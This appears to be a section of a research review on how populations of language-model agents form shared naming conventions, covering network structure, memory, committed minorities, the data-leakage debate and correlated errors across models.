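### Where the minimal game fits and where it fails

The minimal naming game predicts fairly well whether a well-mixed population of language models will agree on a name when the prompt rewards matching, but it predicts poorly which name that will be and how hard it will be to replace.

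| Feature of the minimal game | Does it carry over to language models? |
|---|---|
| Agents act only on their own past games | Yes |
| One of several possible names takes over (symmetry breaking) | Yes, but the names do not have equal chances |
| A small change can tip the population | Yes, but the tipping point depends on the model, and often on the name |
| Agents remember every candidate name until a success | No, where agents see only their last few games |
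| Agents have no preference between names | No |
| A hearer always recognises a name it holds, and never one it doesn't | No, errors go both ways |
| The rules are the same however they are worded | No |

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) asks whether the agreement in the letter game is a real convention. To count as one, behaviour must become more uniform, agents must keep it uniform by affecting something the others have at stake, and repeated runs must be able to end differently. The paper concludes that the letter game passes, but only weakly on the last test, because some names win so often. It also notes that the experimenters created the stake by telling each agent to earn points and awarding them for matching. The letter game therefore cannot show what models would do without such an incentive. The minimal game builds the same pull towards agreement into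 its deletion rule.

A natural repair is to give the minimal game's agents a fixed preference for one name. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) compared this version with populations of 24 agents choosing between two words, using four models and eleven word pairs. Phi-4 populations came closest to the prediction but still differed strongly from it on five pairs. For a given pair, Llama 3.1 populations nearly always settled on the same word. For "her" and "his", all four models had almost the same first-move preferences, yet Phi-4 and Qwen populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". A fixed preference can't reproduce this, because a model's preference changes with the contents of its memory.

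Some populations never agreed. Large groups of Llama agents kept using both "old" and "young", and both "less" and "more". In the minimal game, two names can persist like this only if agents hesitate a great deal.

These tests all used well-mixed populations. Passaro and colleagues have since put such agents on networks and found that the pattern of connections affects how fast they agree and occasionally which word they settle on. The models tested are also limited, and Bin Tareaf cautions that those small enough to run on one consumer graphics card cannot show how the most capable ones behave.

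Flint and colleagues keep the classical approach but replace its fixed rules with measured probabilities. They measure how likely a model is to choose each word given every possible memory. With two words, each remembered game has four possible outcomes, so a full memory of five games has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents, and they measure shorter memories too. They then simulate agents that draw their choices from these probabilities. Equations like those for A and B can track the share of agents with each memory, as x, y and z track the share with each inventory. In their checks, the simulated populations behaved much like populations that called the model before every choice.

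## How do network shape, memory and agents that never switch change the outcome?

In the populations described so far, any two agents could be paired, but working agents often deal with only a few regular partners. Neighbours then agree sooner, but the whole population usually takes longer to agree and sometimes never does. The outcome also depends on how many past games each agent remembers and on whether some agents never switch labels.

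### Why neighbours agree before the population does

In *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues placed the agents of the minimal game on lattices, regular grids such as a line or a square board. In d dimensions, each agent can meet only its 2d nearest neighbours. N agents form about d × N possible pairs instead of N²/2, so the same two agents soon meet again and succeed. Small clusters that share one name appear within the first few rounds of N games each.

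After that, games fail mainly at the boundaries between clusters. Suppose agents are arranged on a line, and every agent to the left of some point holds only A and every agent to the right holds only B. When the two agents at the boundary meet, the hearer stores the other name and now holds both. The next change at the boundary is three times as likely to leave that agent with a single name as to give a neighbour a second one. The boundary therefore stays thin, with at most one agent holding both names about 93% of the time.

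Neither side has an advantage, so the boundary moves at random. At the rate Baronchelli and colleagues calculated, the boundary typically takes about 230 rounds to drift ten places and 23,000 to drift a hundred. When two boundaries meet, the cluster between them disappears.

The width of a cluster therefore grows as the square root of the number of rounds. The agents reach consensus when one cluster spans the whole lattice, whose side is N^(1/d) agents long. This takes on the order of N^(2/d) rounds, or N^(1+2/d) games. For 1,000 agents on a line, that is roughly a million rounds, compared with about 41 in a well-mixed population. This scaling holds up to four dimensions, where the number of games grows as N^1.5, as it does in a well-mixed population.

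Social networks have shortcuts that lattices lack. Dall'Asta and colleagues simulated up to 50,000 agents on random networks and on scale-free ones, where most agents have few partners and a few hubs have many. Names spread across these networks in a few steps, and the populations agreed far sooner than on lattices.

| Network | Games to consensus | Names per agent at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Line | N³ | does not grow with N |
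| Square grid | N² | does not grow with N |
| Random or scale-free, few partners each | about N^1.4 | does not grow with N, on average |
| Well-mixed | N^1.5 | grows as √N |

The exponent of 1.4 has an uncertainty of 0.1, so it isn't good evidence that large sparse networks reach agreement faster than well-mixed populations of the same size. In networks of 10,000 agents, adding links made agreement faster but required more memory. Hubs need more memory than other agents because an agent with k partners holds up to about √k names.

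The population agrees faster when hubs speak more often, which happens if the program picks a hearer at random and then one of its partners as the speaker. If the program picks the speaker first, hubs mostly listen and collect names from different parts of the network.

### Friends of friends

In many social networks, two partners of the same agent are often partners of each other. This is called clustering, and it keeps names circulating within a neighbourhood. Lin, Ren and colleagues isolated its effect in *Naming Game on small-world networks* by giving every agent eight partners and swapping links so that only the clustering changed.

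As in a well-mixed population, memory peaks when failures add names as fast as successes remove them. With m names per agent on average and a success rate of S, this means:

2S(m − 1) = 1 − S, so m = ½(1 + 1/S)

In the simulations, S at the peak was about 0.20 + 0.35C, where C is the share of possible links between an agent's partners that exist. With C = 0, agents would hold three names each. With C = 0.6, S is 0.41 and they would hold 1.7 names each. Clustering therefore reduces the number of names agents hold, but it also slows the growth of groups that share a name, because it is hard for an outside name to spread into a tightly linked neighbourhood.

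An extreme network shape can nearly prevent agreement. Dall'Asta and colleagues built a network of 100 groups. Members of the same group could all meet each other, but only single links joined one group to another. Each group settled on its own name, and the population then kept 100 names for a long time. This lasted longer in larger networks.

### People on the same networks

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had people play a naming game online. Two players saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players did not know how large the group was and earned nothing for agreeing as a group.

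Groups of 24 played on a ring where each person had four neighbours, on a random network with four partners each, or in a well-mixed group. In all the well-mixed groups, one name had spread to more than 60% of players by round 12, and everyone used it by rounds 20 to 22. (In this experiment, a round is about one game per player.)

The ring groups did better at first. In some of them, half the games succeeded as early as round 4, while players in well-mixed groups were still failing to match with new partners. But after 25 rounds, the success rate on the ring and on the random network had not passed 75%, and the most popular name in these groups had reached only 33% of players on average. Groups of 48 showed the same pattern.

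So people on sparse networks formed local names, much as the simulated agents do. The experiment ended after 25 rounds, so it can't show how long those names would have lasted. In the minimal game, agents on a sparse random network do eventually agree on a single name.

### Language models with few partners

Passaro and colleagues ran the game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. That is far too many to call a language model before every choice, so their agents drew words from the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each agent remembered five games and chose between two words, such as "she" and "he". The researchers compared a well-mixed population with three sparse networks: one where every agent had exactly four partners, one with large hubs, and one where the number of partners varied only modestly.

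For three of the models, well-mixed populations were generally the fastest to agree, and populations on the network where each agent had four partners were the slowest. QwQ agents choosing between "she" and "he" took 12.2 times as long on that network, but only 1.3 times as long for "Mexican" and "American". Increasing the number of partners to 16 removed most of the delay, and no QwQ population then took more than 1.8 times as long as a well-mixed one. Llama populations followed no consistent order, and for three word pairs they were fastest on the sparsest network.

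Sparse networks sometimes changed the winner too. This happened in two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, both with GPT-4o. In one, well-mixed populations of 10,000 agents always settled on "she", but when each agent had only four partners, 95% of populations settled on "he". With 100,000 agents, all of the sparse populations did. The other reversal was from "tall" to "short". Both reversals became more consistent as populations grew, so chance in small groups can't explain them.

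A sparse network can also produce agreement where a well-mixed population has none. The large Llama populations kept using both "young" and "old" when well-mixed, but with four fixed partners per agent they settled on one word every time, typically within 64 to 79 rounds. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every game, keeping the number per agent the same, no population reached consensus. Agreement therefore depended on repeated contact with the same partners, not just on having few of them. For "less" and "more", even fixed partners almost never helped.

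Hubs, the agents with many partners, gained little from their extra experience. They typically reached a given success rate in about two-thirds of the time that agents with few partners needed, but by then they had played more than eight times as many games. A hub can't succeed consistently while the agents it meets still disagree.

### More memory, and success that hides a split

Passaro and colleagues kept memory fixed, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied it in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. Their 16 agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten games. The study tested eight networks, with 18 runs for each combination of network and memory length, or 432 runs in all.

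Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of the networks "decentralised" and four "centralised", but none has hubs, because every agent has exactly three partners. The centralised networks have more clustering and longer paths between agents. The table shows how many games each kind took to settle. A network has settled once the number of letters in use comes close to its final level and stays there.

| Network | Games remembered | Games until settled | Matches in the last 50 games |
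|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 5 | 482 | 91.5% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 5 | 284 | 90.6% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

With a memory of ten games, the centralised networks settled in 190 games, about three times faster than the other networks, which took 615. But they settled on several letters, with different neighbourhoods using different ones. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and the centralised networks always kept more.

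In a clustered neighbourhood, an agent's long memory fills up with the same local letter, so the agent soon stops changing its choice. When an agent's partners come from different parts of the network, its memory fills up with conflicting letters, some of them out of date, and it takes longer to settle on one.

Pairs matched about 90% of the time in populations that were still split. This can happen when few links connect the groups. Suppose 16 agents have three partners each, which makes 24 links. If eight agents use M, the other eight use Q, and only two links connect the groups, then the other 22 links join agents that agree, and 92% of games succeed. If any two of the 16 agents could meet, only 47% of games would succeed.

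One population can have a higher match rate than another and still be further from agreement. With a memory of ten, centralised networks had more matches than decentralised ones but also more competing letters. Counting the labels in use, or pairing agents that don't normally meet, is a better way to tell whether a whole population agrees.

A split mainly lowers the match rates of agents that connect different neighbourhoods. Betweenness measures this position as the share of a network's shortest paths that run through an agent. With a memory of ten, an agent whose betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average had a match rate about 7 percentage points lower. Agents in tight neighbourhoods had higher match rates than average.

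### What the agents respond to

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two simple rules for predicting each choice. Under fictitious play, an agent uses its partners' recent choices to pick the letter that the next partner is most likely to use. Under reinforcement learning, it picks the letter that has given it the highest average reward.

The two rules can favour different labels. Suppose an agent chose P in all five games it remembers, while two of its partners chose P and three chose Y. The agent gained 100 points twice and lost 50 three times, so P has earned it an average of 10 points per game. The agent never tried Y, so Y has earned nothing and reinforcement learning favours P. Fictitious play favours Y because three of the five partners chose it, so its expected score is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40.

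Fictitious play gave the better fit at every memory length, so the agents seem to act more on beliefs about what their partners will choose than on their own past rewards. The prompt probably contributed to this. It included an instruction to work out from the history which letter was most likely to succeed in the next round, which is close to an instruction to forecast the partner's choice.

Other models would probably make similar choices. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 94%. That test covered single decisions, and small differences can add up over a whole run.

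### Fixing the format of messages

An agent can remember a partner's label only if it can find the label in the message. In *SIGN* (Zhang and Woisetschläger, 2025), 12 or 24 agents running Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, chose among 12 names. Some wrote free text, and a program tried to extract a name from it. Others had to put the name in a short fixed template and got one reminder if they failed.

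The abstract reports that agreement was up to 5.8 times higher when agents used the template. That figure matches the ratio of agreement among template agents with a memory of ten games (0.639) to agreement among free-text agents with no memory (0.111). When both groups had the same memory, the template roughly doubled agreement, for example from 0.278 to 0.611 with 12 agents and a memory of five games.

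With the template, populations also reached 50% agreement using about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). With Llama 3.2 3B, however, agreement rose only from about 0.65–0.70 to 0.75–0.80. Each setting had just three runs, and average agreement among the Phi-3 agents stayed below two-thirds. A fixed format seems to be a simple way to speed up agreement, but these populations still did not reach consensus.

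### How a few agents can overturn a name

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, started with a population in which everyone used B, except for a share p of committed agents that always used A. Let x, y and z again be the shares of ordinary agents that hold only A, only B and both. The equations for two names gain one new term each:

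dx/dt = −xy + z² + xz + (3/2)pz

dy/dt = −xy + z² + yz − py

The term −py covers committed agents speaking to agents that hold only B, which then store A as well. The term (3/2)pz covers meetings between a committed agent and an agent that holds both names. If the committed agent speaks, the other agent always drops B, which contributes pz. If the other agent speaks, it says A half the time and then drops B, which contributes the remaining ½pz.

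B persists because agents with both names mostly meet agents that use B, and those meetings make them drop A. With 5% committed agents, this effect balances the spread of A when about 89% of the population still holds only B and 6% holds both. As the committed share p grows, more of the population holds both names. About 65% still holds only B just below p ≈ 9.8%, but above that value the balance fails and everybody ends up with A.

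When the share of agents that never switch is above the critical mass, the time the others take to adopt their label grows only as ln N, where N is the population size. Below the critical mass, that time grows exponentially with N, so doubling the population roughly squares it. In a group of a few dozen agents, a smaller minority may still prevail by chance.

The figure of about 10% depends on the rules and the population. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found a critical mass of about 7% when only the hearer updates after a success. Baronchelli's review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for populations whose members differ in how committed they are. According to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), the minority needed shrinks as the other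 agents' opinions become more diverse.

A single committed agent can overturn a convention when the other agents hesitate to accept agreements. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes this happening in a simulated population of 327, with links taken from data on real contacts. The agents met in groups and accepted an agreement with a probability of only 0.336. That is just above the pairwise game's threshold of 1/3, near which a majority has almost no influence on agents that hold both names.

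### Why people needed 25%

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested critical mass with 194 people in ten well-mixed groups of 20 to 30, playing the same face-naming game. Once everyone in a group used one name, the researchers added confederates who always entered another.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end, compared with at least 72% in the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the minority succeeded only in the group with the extra confederate.

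The researchers explain the higher threshold with a model, essentially fictitious play, in which people remember their last M partners and pick the name that would have done best against them. With two names, a player switches once more than half of the remembered partners used the new one. If 25% of partners are confederates and everyone else uses the old name, a player who remembers three games has a 16% chance of seeing such a majority, while a player who remembers twelve has a 1.4% chance. Longer memory therefore makes a convention harder to overturn, because more partners must use the new name before a player switches.

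The model correctly predicted 80% of the players' choices when it assumed a memory of 9 to 13 games. With a memory of 12 games, it predicts a critical mass of 24.3% in large populations. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value. Even in their model, the critical mass is lower for people with shorter memories, and it stays well below 50% for people who remember more than 100 games.

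### Where the committed agents sit

Which agents are committed matters a great deal on a network, but not in a well-mixed population. Passaro and colleagues took networks of 10,000 agents that had settled on one word and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned it in at least half the runs. The table gives medians for the network with large hubs, pooling all four models and both words of each pair. The last column is a rough estimate from the published numbers of partners, and it counts each link as two ends, one at each agent it joins.

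| Committed agents | Median critical mass | Number of agents | Share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 260 | about 16% |
| Random agents | 16% | 1,600 | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest partners | 35% | 3,490 | about 17% |

The last column suggests that committed agents needed about the same share of places in games wherever they were in the network. The simulation picked a random link for each game, so an agent's share of link ends is also its share of places in games. Hubs have more links, so fewer committed agents were needed there to reach that share. On the network without large hubs, the median thresholds were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4% of agents, and all three come to about 13% of link ends. Results varied widely between models and words, so this pattern in the medians can't predict the threshold for a particular case.

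When committed agents are placed at random, how the networks compare depends on the model. The next table shows the median critical mass needed to overturn the word that well-mixed populations prefer, then the median for the other word.

| Model | Preferred word, four partners each | Preferred word, well-mixed | Other word, four partners each | Other word, well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
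| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Phi-4's conventions were more than twice as hard to overturn in a well-mixed population as on the sparse network. Xie and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in the minimal game, where the threshold was slightly lower on sparse random networks. By contrast, Llama's preferred words were harder to overturn on the sparse network than in a well-mixed population. Its other words had almost no resistance in either case. Some conventions, including "her" over "his", collapsed without any committed agents, as the letter Q did in Ashery and colleagues' experiments.

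All these thresholds are for two words and a memory of five games. Passaro and colleagues point out that with a longer list of words, a population can move from one convention to another indirectly, which can change how many committed agents an attacker needs.

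## Is the agreement negotiated, or inherited from shared training?

When 24 copies of a language model all end up writing "M", they may have settled on it by reacting to one another's choices. Or they may have favoured M from the start because they share the same training, in which case they would have agreed without interacting. Shared training could also lead models from different companies to agree, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

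The two explanations predict different results.

| Experiment | If interaction settles the label | If training settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run many times | Different labels win | The same label wins |
| Ask the agents separately | They choose different labels | They choose the same label |
| Mix models with opposite leanings | The group still settles on one label | Each model keeps its own label |
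| Replace words with meaningless strings | The group still agrees | Agreement mostly disappears |

Real populations often fit neither column. Llama-3 populations chose M over Q in all 40 runs, which suggests a preference inherited from training, but single agents had no significant preference on their first move, so interaction seems to matter too. Training had apparently shaped how the agents responded to past games, and this influence didn't show until they had some games in memory. Using meaningless strings as labels doesn't remove such preferences, since the untuned Llama-3.1 came to prefer one of two random strings after a single game.

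### The data leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections to Ashery and colleagues' letter game. The first is that the program deletes an agent's other names after a match, so the agent trivially repeats the successful one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in June 2025, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. They were studying how the whole population agrees rather than why one pair does.

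In the experiments, the model itself chooses each letter. Llama-3.1 agents that remembered only successful games with Q still switched to M, which they could not have done if the program had removed M as an option.

The second objection is that the models may already know how such games go. Published research on coordination games is probably in their training data, so they may be repeating its findings (the "data leakage" of the title). Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup reminded them of, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted the ending, though less reliably.

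Ashery and colleagues reply that an agent can't work out which letter to pick just from knowing the game, because all the letters earn the same reward. They chose the game partly for this reason. By contrast, the literature describes a typical outcome for the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. When the researchers informally asked models about that game, most answered that they had relied on this outcome.

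They also point out that the models had misunderstood the situation. GPT-4.1 predicted that "players" would lock in to their first successful choice, which fits a game between the same two people played repeatedly. When Ashery and colleagues asked directly, every model answered in all five attempts that it was facing one opponent. If agents had rigidly locked in as GPT-4.1 predicted, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed.

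Their other main argument is that populations could change an established letter. Committed agents could make them switch, and Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. If the models had only been repeating an outcome from their training data, they would have kept the established letter.

These arguments count against the idea that agents memorised the outcome, but agents could still have memorised a strategy. An agent that learned from its training text to repeat successes, and to adapt when partners stop matching, would reach consensus and would also adopt a determined minority's label. Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may know from training that repeating a success is sensible, and don't see this as a problem. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call the result spontaneous. The strategy may well come from training, but the literature on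 coordination games doesn't explain why M should beat Q.

People bring prior knowledge to these games as well. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the labels would show whether the agreement was negotiated, because a model could still recognise the payoffs. They want either a completely new game or control over the training data. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, simply removed the payoffs. Agents running GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 took turns naming a fixed object with made-up labels, and only the listener remembered each exchange. The populations still moved towards a single label. In one experiment with 24 GPT-4o agents and three labels, each label won some of the runs.

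So agents can agree without a points table to recognise, although they could still have recognised the task as a naming game. But agreement was slow. The number of interactions needed grew roughly as N², the rate for random drift, whereas in the letter game larger populations needed about as many rounds as smaller ones. The points probably cause much of the pull towards the majority in the letter game, though Tanaka's game differed in other ways too.

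### Why large groups always pick the same word

In a study later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Flint and colleagues compared the word a single agent preferred before its first game with the word that groups settled on. Llama and GPT-4o agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and interaction strengthened that preference. Individually, they were neutral between "African" and "White", but groups favoured "African". Single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups settled on "gay".

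The number of agents also mattered. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. When GPT-4o populations chose between "African" and "White", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest of four populations, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the populations grew. Once populations were large enough, every one that reached consensus chose the same word. Llama needed only two agents for "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 simulated agents for "Black" and "White".

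Large groups are predictable because chance averages out. Suppose each agent has a 52% chance of picking A on its first move. With 24 agents, B is ahead after everyone's first move about 34% of the time. With 10,000 agents, this happens only about 3 times in 100,000. A leaning that appears after a few games also makes large groups more predictable, because the share of agents with each history is nearly the same in every run.

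Flint and colleagues describe this with one equation for each possible memory. An agent that remembers up to five games between two words can have 1,365 different memories, counting the empty one. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents whose memory changes when they play. The sum covers agents whose memory becomes k, where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after playing one with memory j. Every agent starts with an empty memory, so the equations always follow the same path to the same result. Small populations can deviate from that path by chance, but large ones stay close to it.

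In these equations, most pairs of words behave in one of two ways. For some pairs, consensus on the losing word is unstable, so a few deviations are enough to start a switch. For others, consensus on either word is stable, but a population that starts with empty memories always moves towards the same one.

Tanaka's model gives a formula for the size at which a leaning takes over from luck. Each agent holds a probability for each label. The speaker draws a label from its own probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. If a small bias h multiplies the odds that a speaker says label A by e^h, then in a population of N agents that starts evenly split between two labels,

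chance that A wins ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

For example, let h = 0.004, so that an undecided speaker says A 50.1% of the time, and let α = 0.2. A then wins about 54% of runs with 8 agents, 88% with 100 and nearly all with 800. Detecting a bias this small reliably by testing single agents would take around a million answers. Similarly, in Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, "Cat" and "Dog" each won some runs with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

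The formula also gives researchers a baseline. If the labels are neutral, each should win equally often over many runs, whatever the size of the group. If the winner becomes more predictable as the group grows, that is a sign that the agents favor one label, even if the preference is too weak to detect in single agents.

Flint and colleagues used copies of one model in each group, so none of these results cover groups that mix different models. Two of the four models favoured "her" and the other two "his", so mixing them would be an obvious test. City St George's, the London university where Flint and Baronchelli work, lists mixed populations among the next steps. It also stresses that the biases are mismatches between single agents and groups within this task, and that the study did not measure departures from human values.

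### Is it still a convention if it never varies?

In November 2026, Anagnou and Salge argued that a population has a real convention only if repeated runs can end differently. Above the threshold size, Flint and colleagues' populations fail this requirement because they settle on the same word in every run. Anagnou and Salge call this "social scaffolding", meaning that the agents influence one another but the structure of the situation determines the outcome.

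They compare the word game to high-frequency trading, where firms race to react to prices faster than their rivals and always end up pushing towards the highest possible speed. By contrast, when researchers ran a simulation of price-setting algorithms 1,000 times under identical conditions, the algorithms settled on prices that differed from run to run. In the word game, the pressure towards one outcome comes from preferences that the agents acquired in training and then amplified in each other.

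The argument is convincing where consensus on the losing word is unstable, because no population could keep using that word. It is less convincing where both words are stable, because a population that started with the losing word would keep it. Each agent would use the word because the others did, which is most of what people mean by a convention. Anagnou and Salge consider this case and reject it because no population starting from similar conditions ever reaches consensus on the losing word. Their test is a good way to find out whether training chose the word, but a poorer guide to what keeps it in use afterwards.

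### Measuring leaning and influence separately

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, borrowed a method from the physics of magnets to measure both effects. Agents sat on a square grid, each in a state of "yes" or "no". The program repeatedly picked an agent, told it the states of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like to have. De Nobili then fitted the answers to

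ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = 2(h + Jk)

where k is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no". The value of h measures the agent's own leaning, and J measures how much each neighbour influences it.

The leaning was stronger in all three small models tested. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B had h ≈ 2.8 and J ≈ 0.35. With four neighbours saying "no", k is −4 and the right side is 2 × (2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still says "yes" about 94% of the time. For Phi-4-mini, J was close to zero, so agents practically ignored their neighbours. Most agents in these populations would have said "yes" whatever their neighbours said, so the populations only appeared to have reached agreement.

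The result depends on the task. Weak influence isn't surprising here, because "yes" is hardly a neutral label and the prompt gave agents no reason to match their neighbours. The method is more widely useful, since it needs only a log of what each agent saw and chose. De Nobili concludes that when the agents' own leaning dominates, agreement among many copies of a model is no better evidence than one copy answering many times.

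*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often such repeated answers are correct. It sampled 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time.

### Models that never meet

Different models can share mistakes even if they have never exchanged a message. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

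| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on HuggingFace. The errors of more accurate models were also more similar, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

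The random baseline probably makes the overlap look more surprising than it is. Question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, so people who have never met also tend to choose the same ones. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from shared training. The effects of company and architecture are harder to explain this way, since all the models answered the same questions.

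Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had data on people for comparison. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

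9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Across three sets of sentences, the figure was between 2.2 and 2.5 for the models and between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators. People also share some mistakes, but considerably less often than these models did.

### Five models that agree

Suppose five models each decide whether a help desk ticket is urgent, and each matches the staff's judgement 80% of the time, for urgent and non-urgent tickets alike. If all five give the same answer, how likely is it to be right?

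If their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and all wrong with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.00032), or 99.9%.

Now suppose that on a share c of tickets, all five models give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other tickets, they err independently. The chance that all are right becomes 0.8c + 0.328(1 − c), and the chance that all are wrong becomes 0.2c + 0.00032(1 − c).

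| Share of tickets with a common answer | All five right | All five wrong | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 2.0% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 10.0% | 84.9% |
| All | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

Even a little sharing makes agreement much weaker evidence, because independent models almost never all make the same mistake. At 10% sharing, nearly every unanimous error comes from a common answer, whether the models got it from training or from conversation. If four agents simply adopt the first one's label, their agreement adds no evidence that the label is right, so the consensus of 24 agents in a naming game shouldn't count as 24 independent votes.

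Real models are less extreme than this example. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, individual judges were right about 68% of the time, and unanimous labels were right 90.9% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous labels would have been right 99.99% of the time. The common-answer calculation, with c set to the measured correlation of 0.391, gives about 69%. The judges' agreement was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than agreement among nine independent opinions would have been.

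Measuring errors in pairs can also miss failures that affect every model at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably. Models that all fail on a problem may also give different wrong answers, so the figure doesn't directly measure false agreement.

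Choosing models from different families seems an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

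In one of the comparisons, which read the models' judgements from their internal activations, the average correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, these correlations imply that both would accept 9.8% of false claims when they come from the same family and 8.2% when they come from different ones. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 4%. The measured drop was even smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Choosing a more accurate second model can easily help more than choosing one from a different company.

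Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the first claim and accept the second, the check misses their error because their answers are consistent.

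## Do AI agents develop shared names when nobody asks them to?

AI agents develop shared names even when nobody asks them to, but most of the names they coin don't spread. In the letter game, the researchers supplied the names and awarded points for matching. Agents doing other work get no points for using the same word, and they can describe a thing instead of naming it.

In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds (simulated environments divided into squares) and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had encountered it more often, and adoption was highest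 near the agent that had coined it. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names were more successful.

The minimal naming game predicts only part of this. In that game, a hearer stores every name it hears, however long, and every conversation is about the same object. The local spread looks more like the game on a lattice, where neighbours agree first. But clusters on a lattice keep growing until the whole population uses one name, whereas most of these names stopped spreading.

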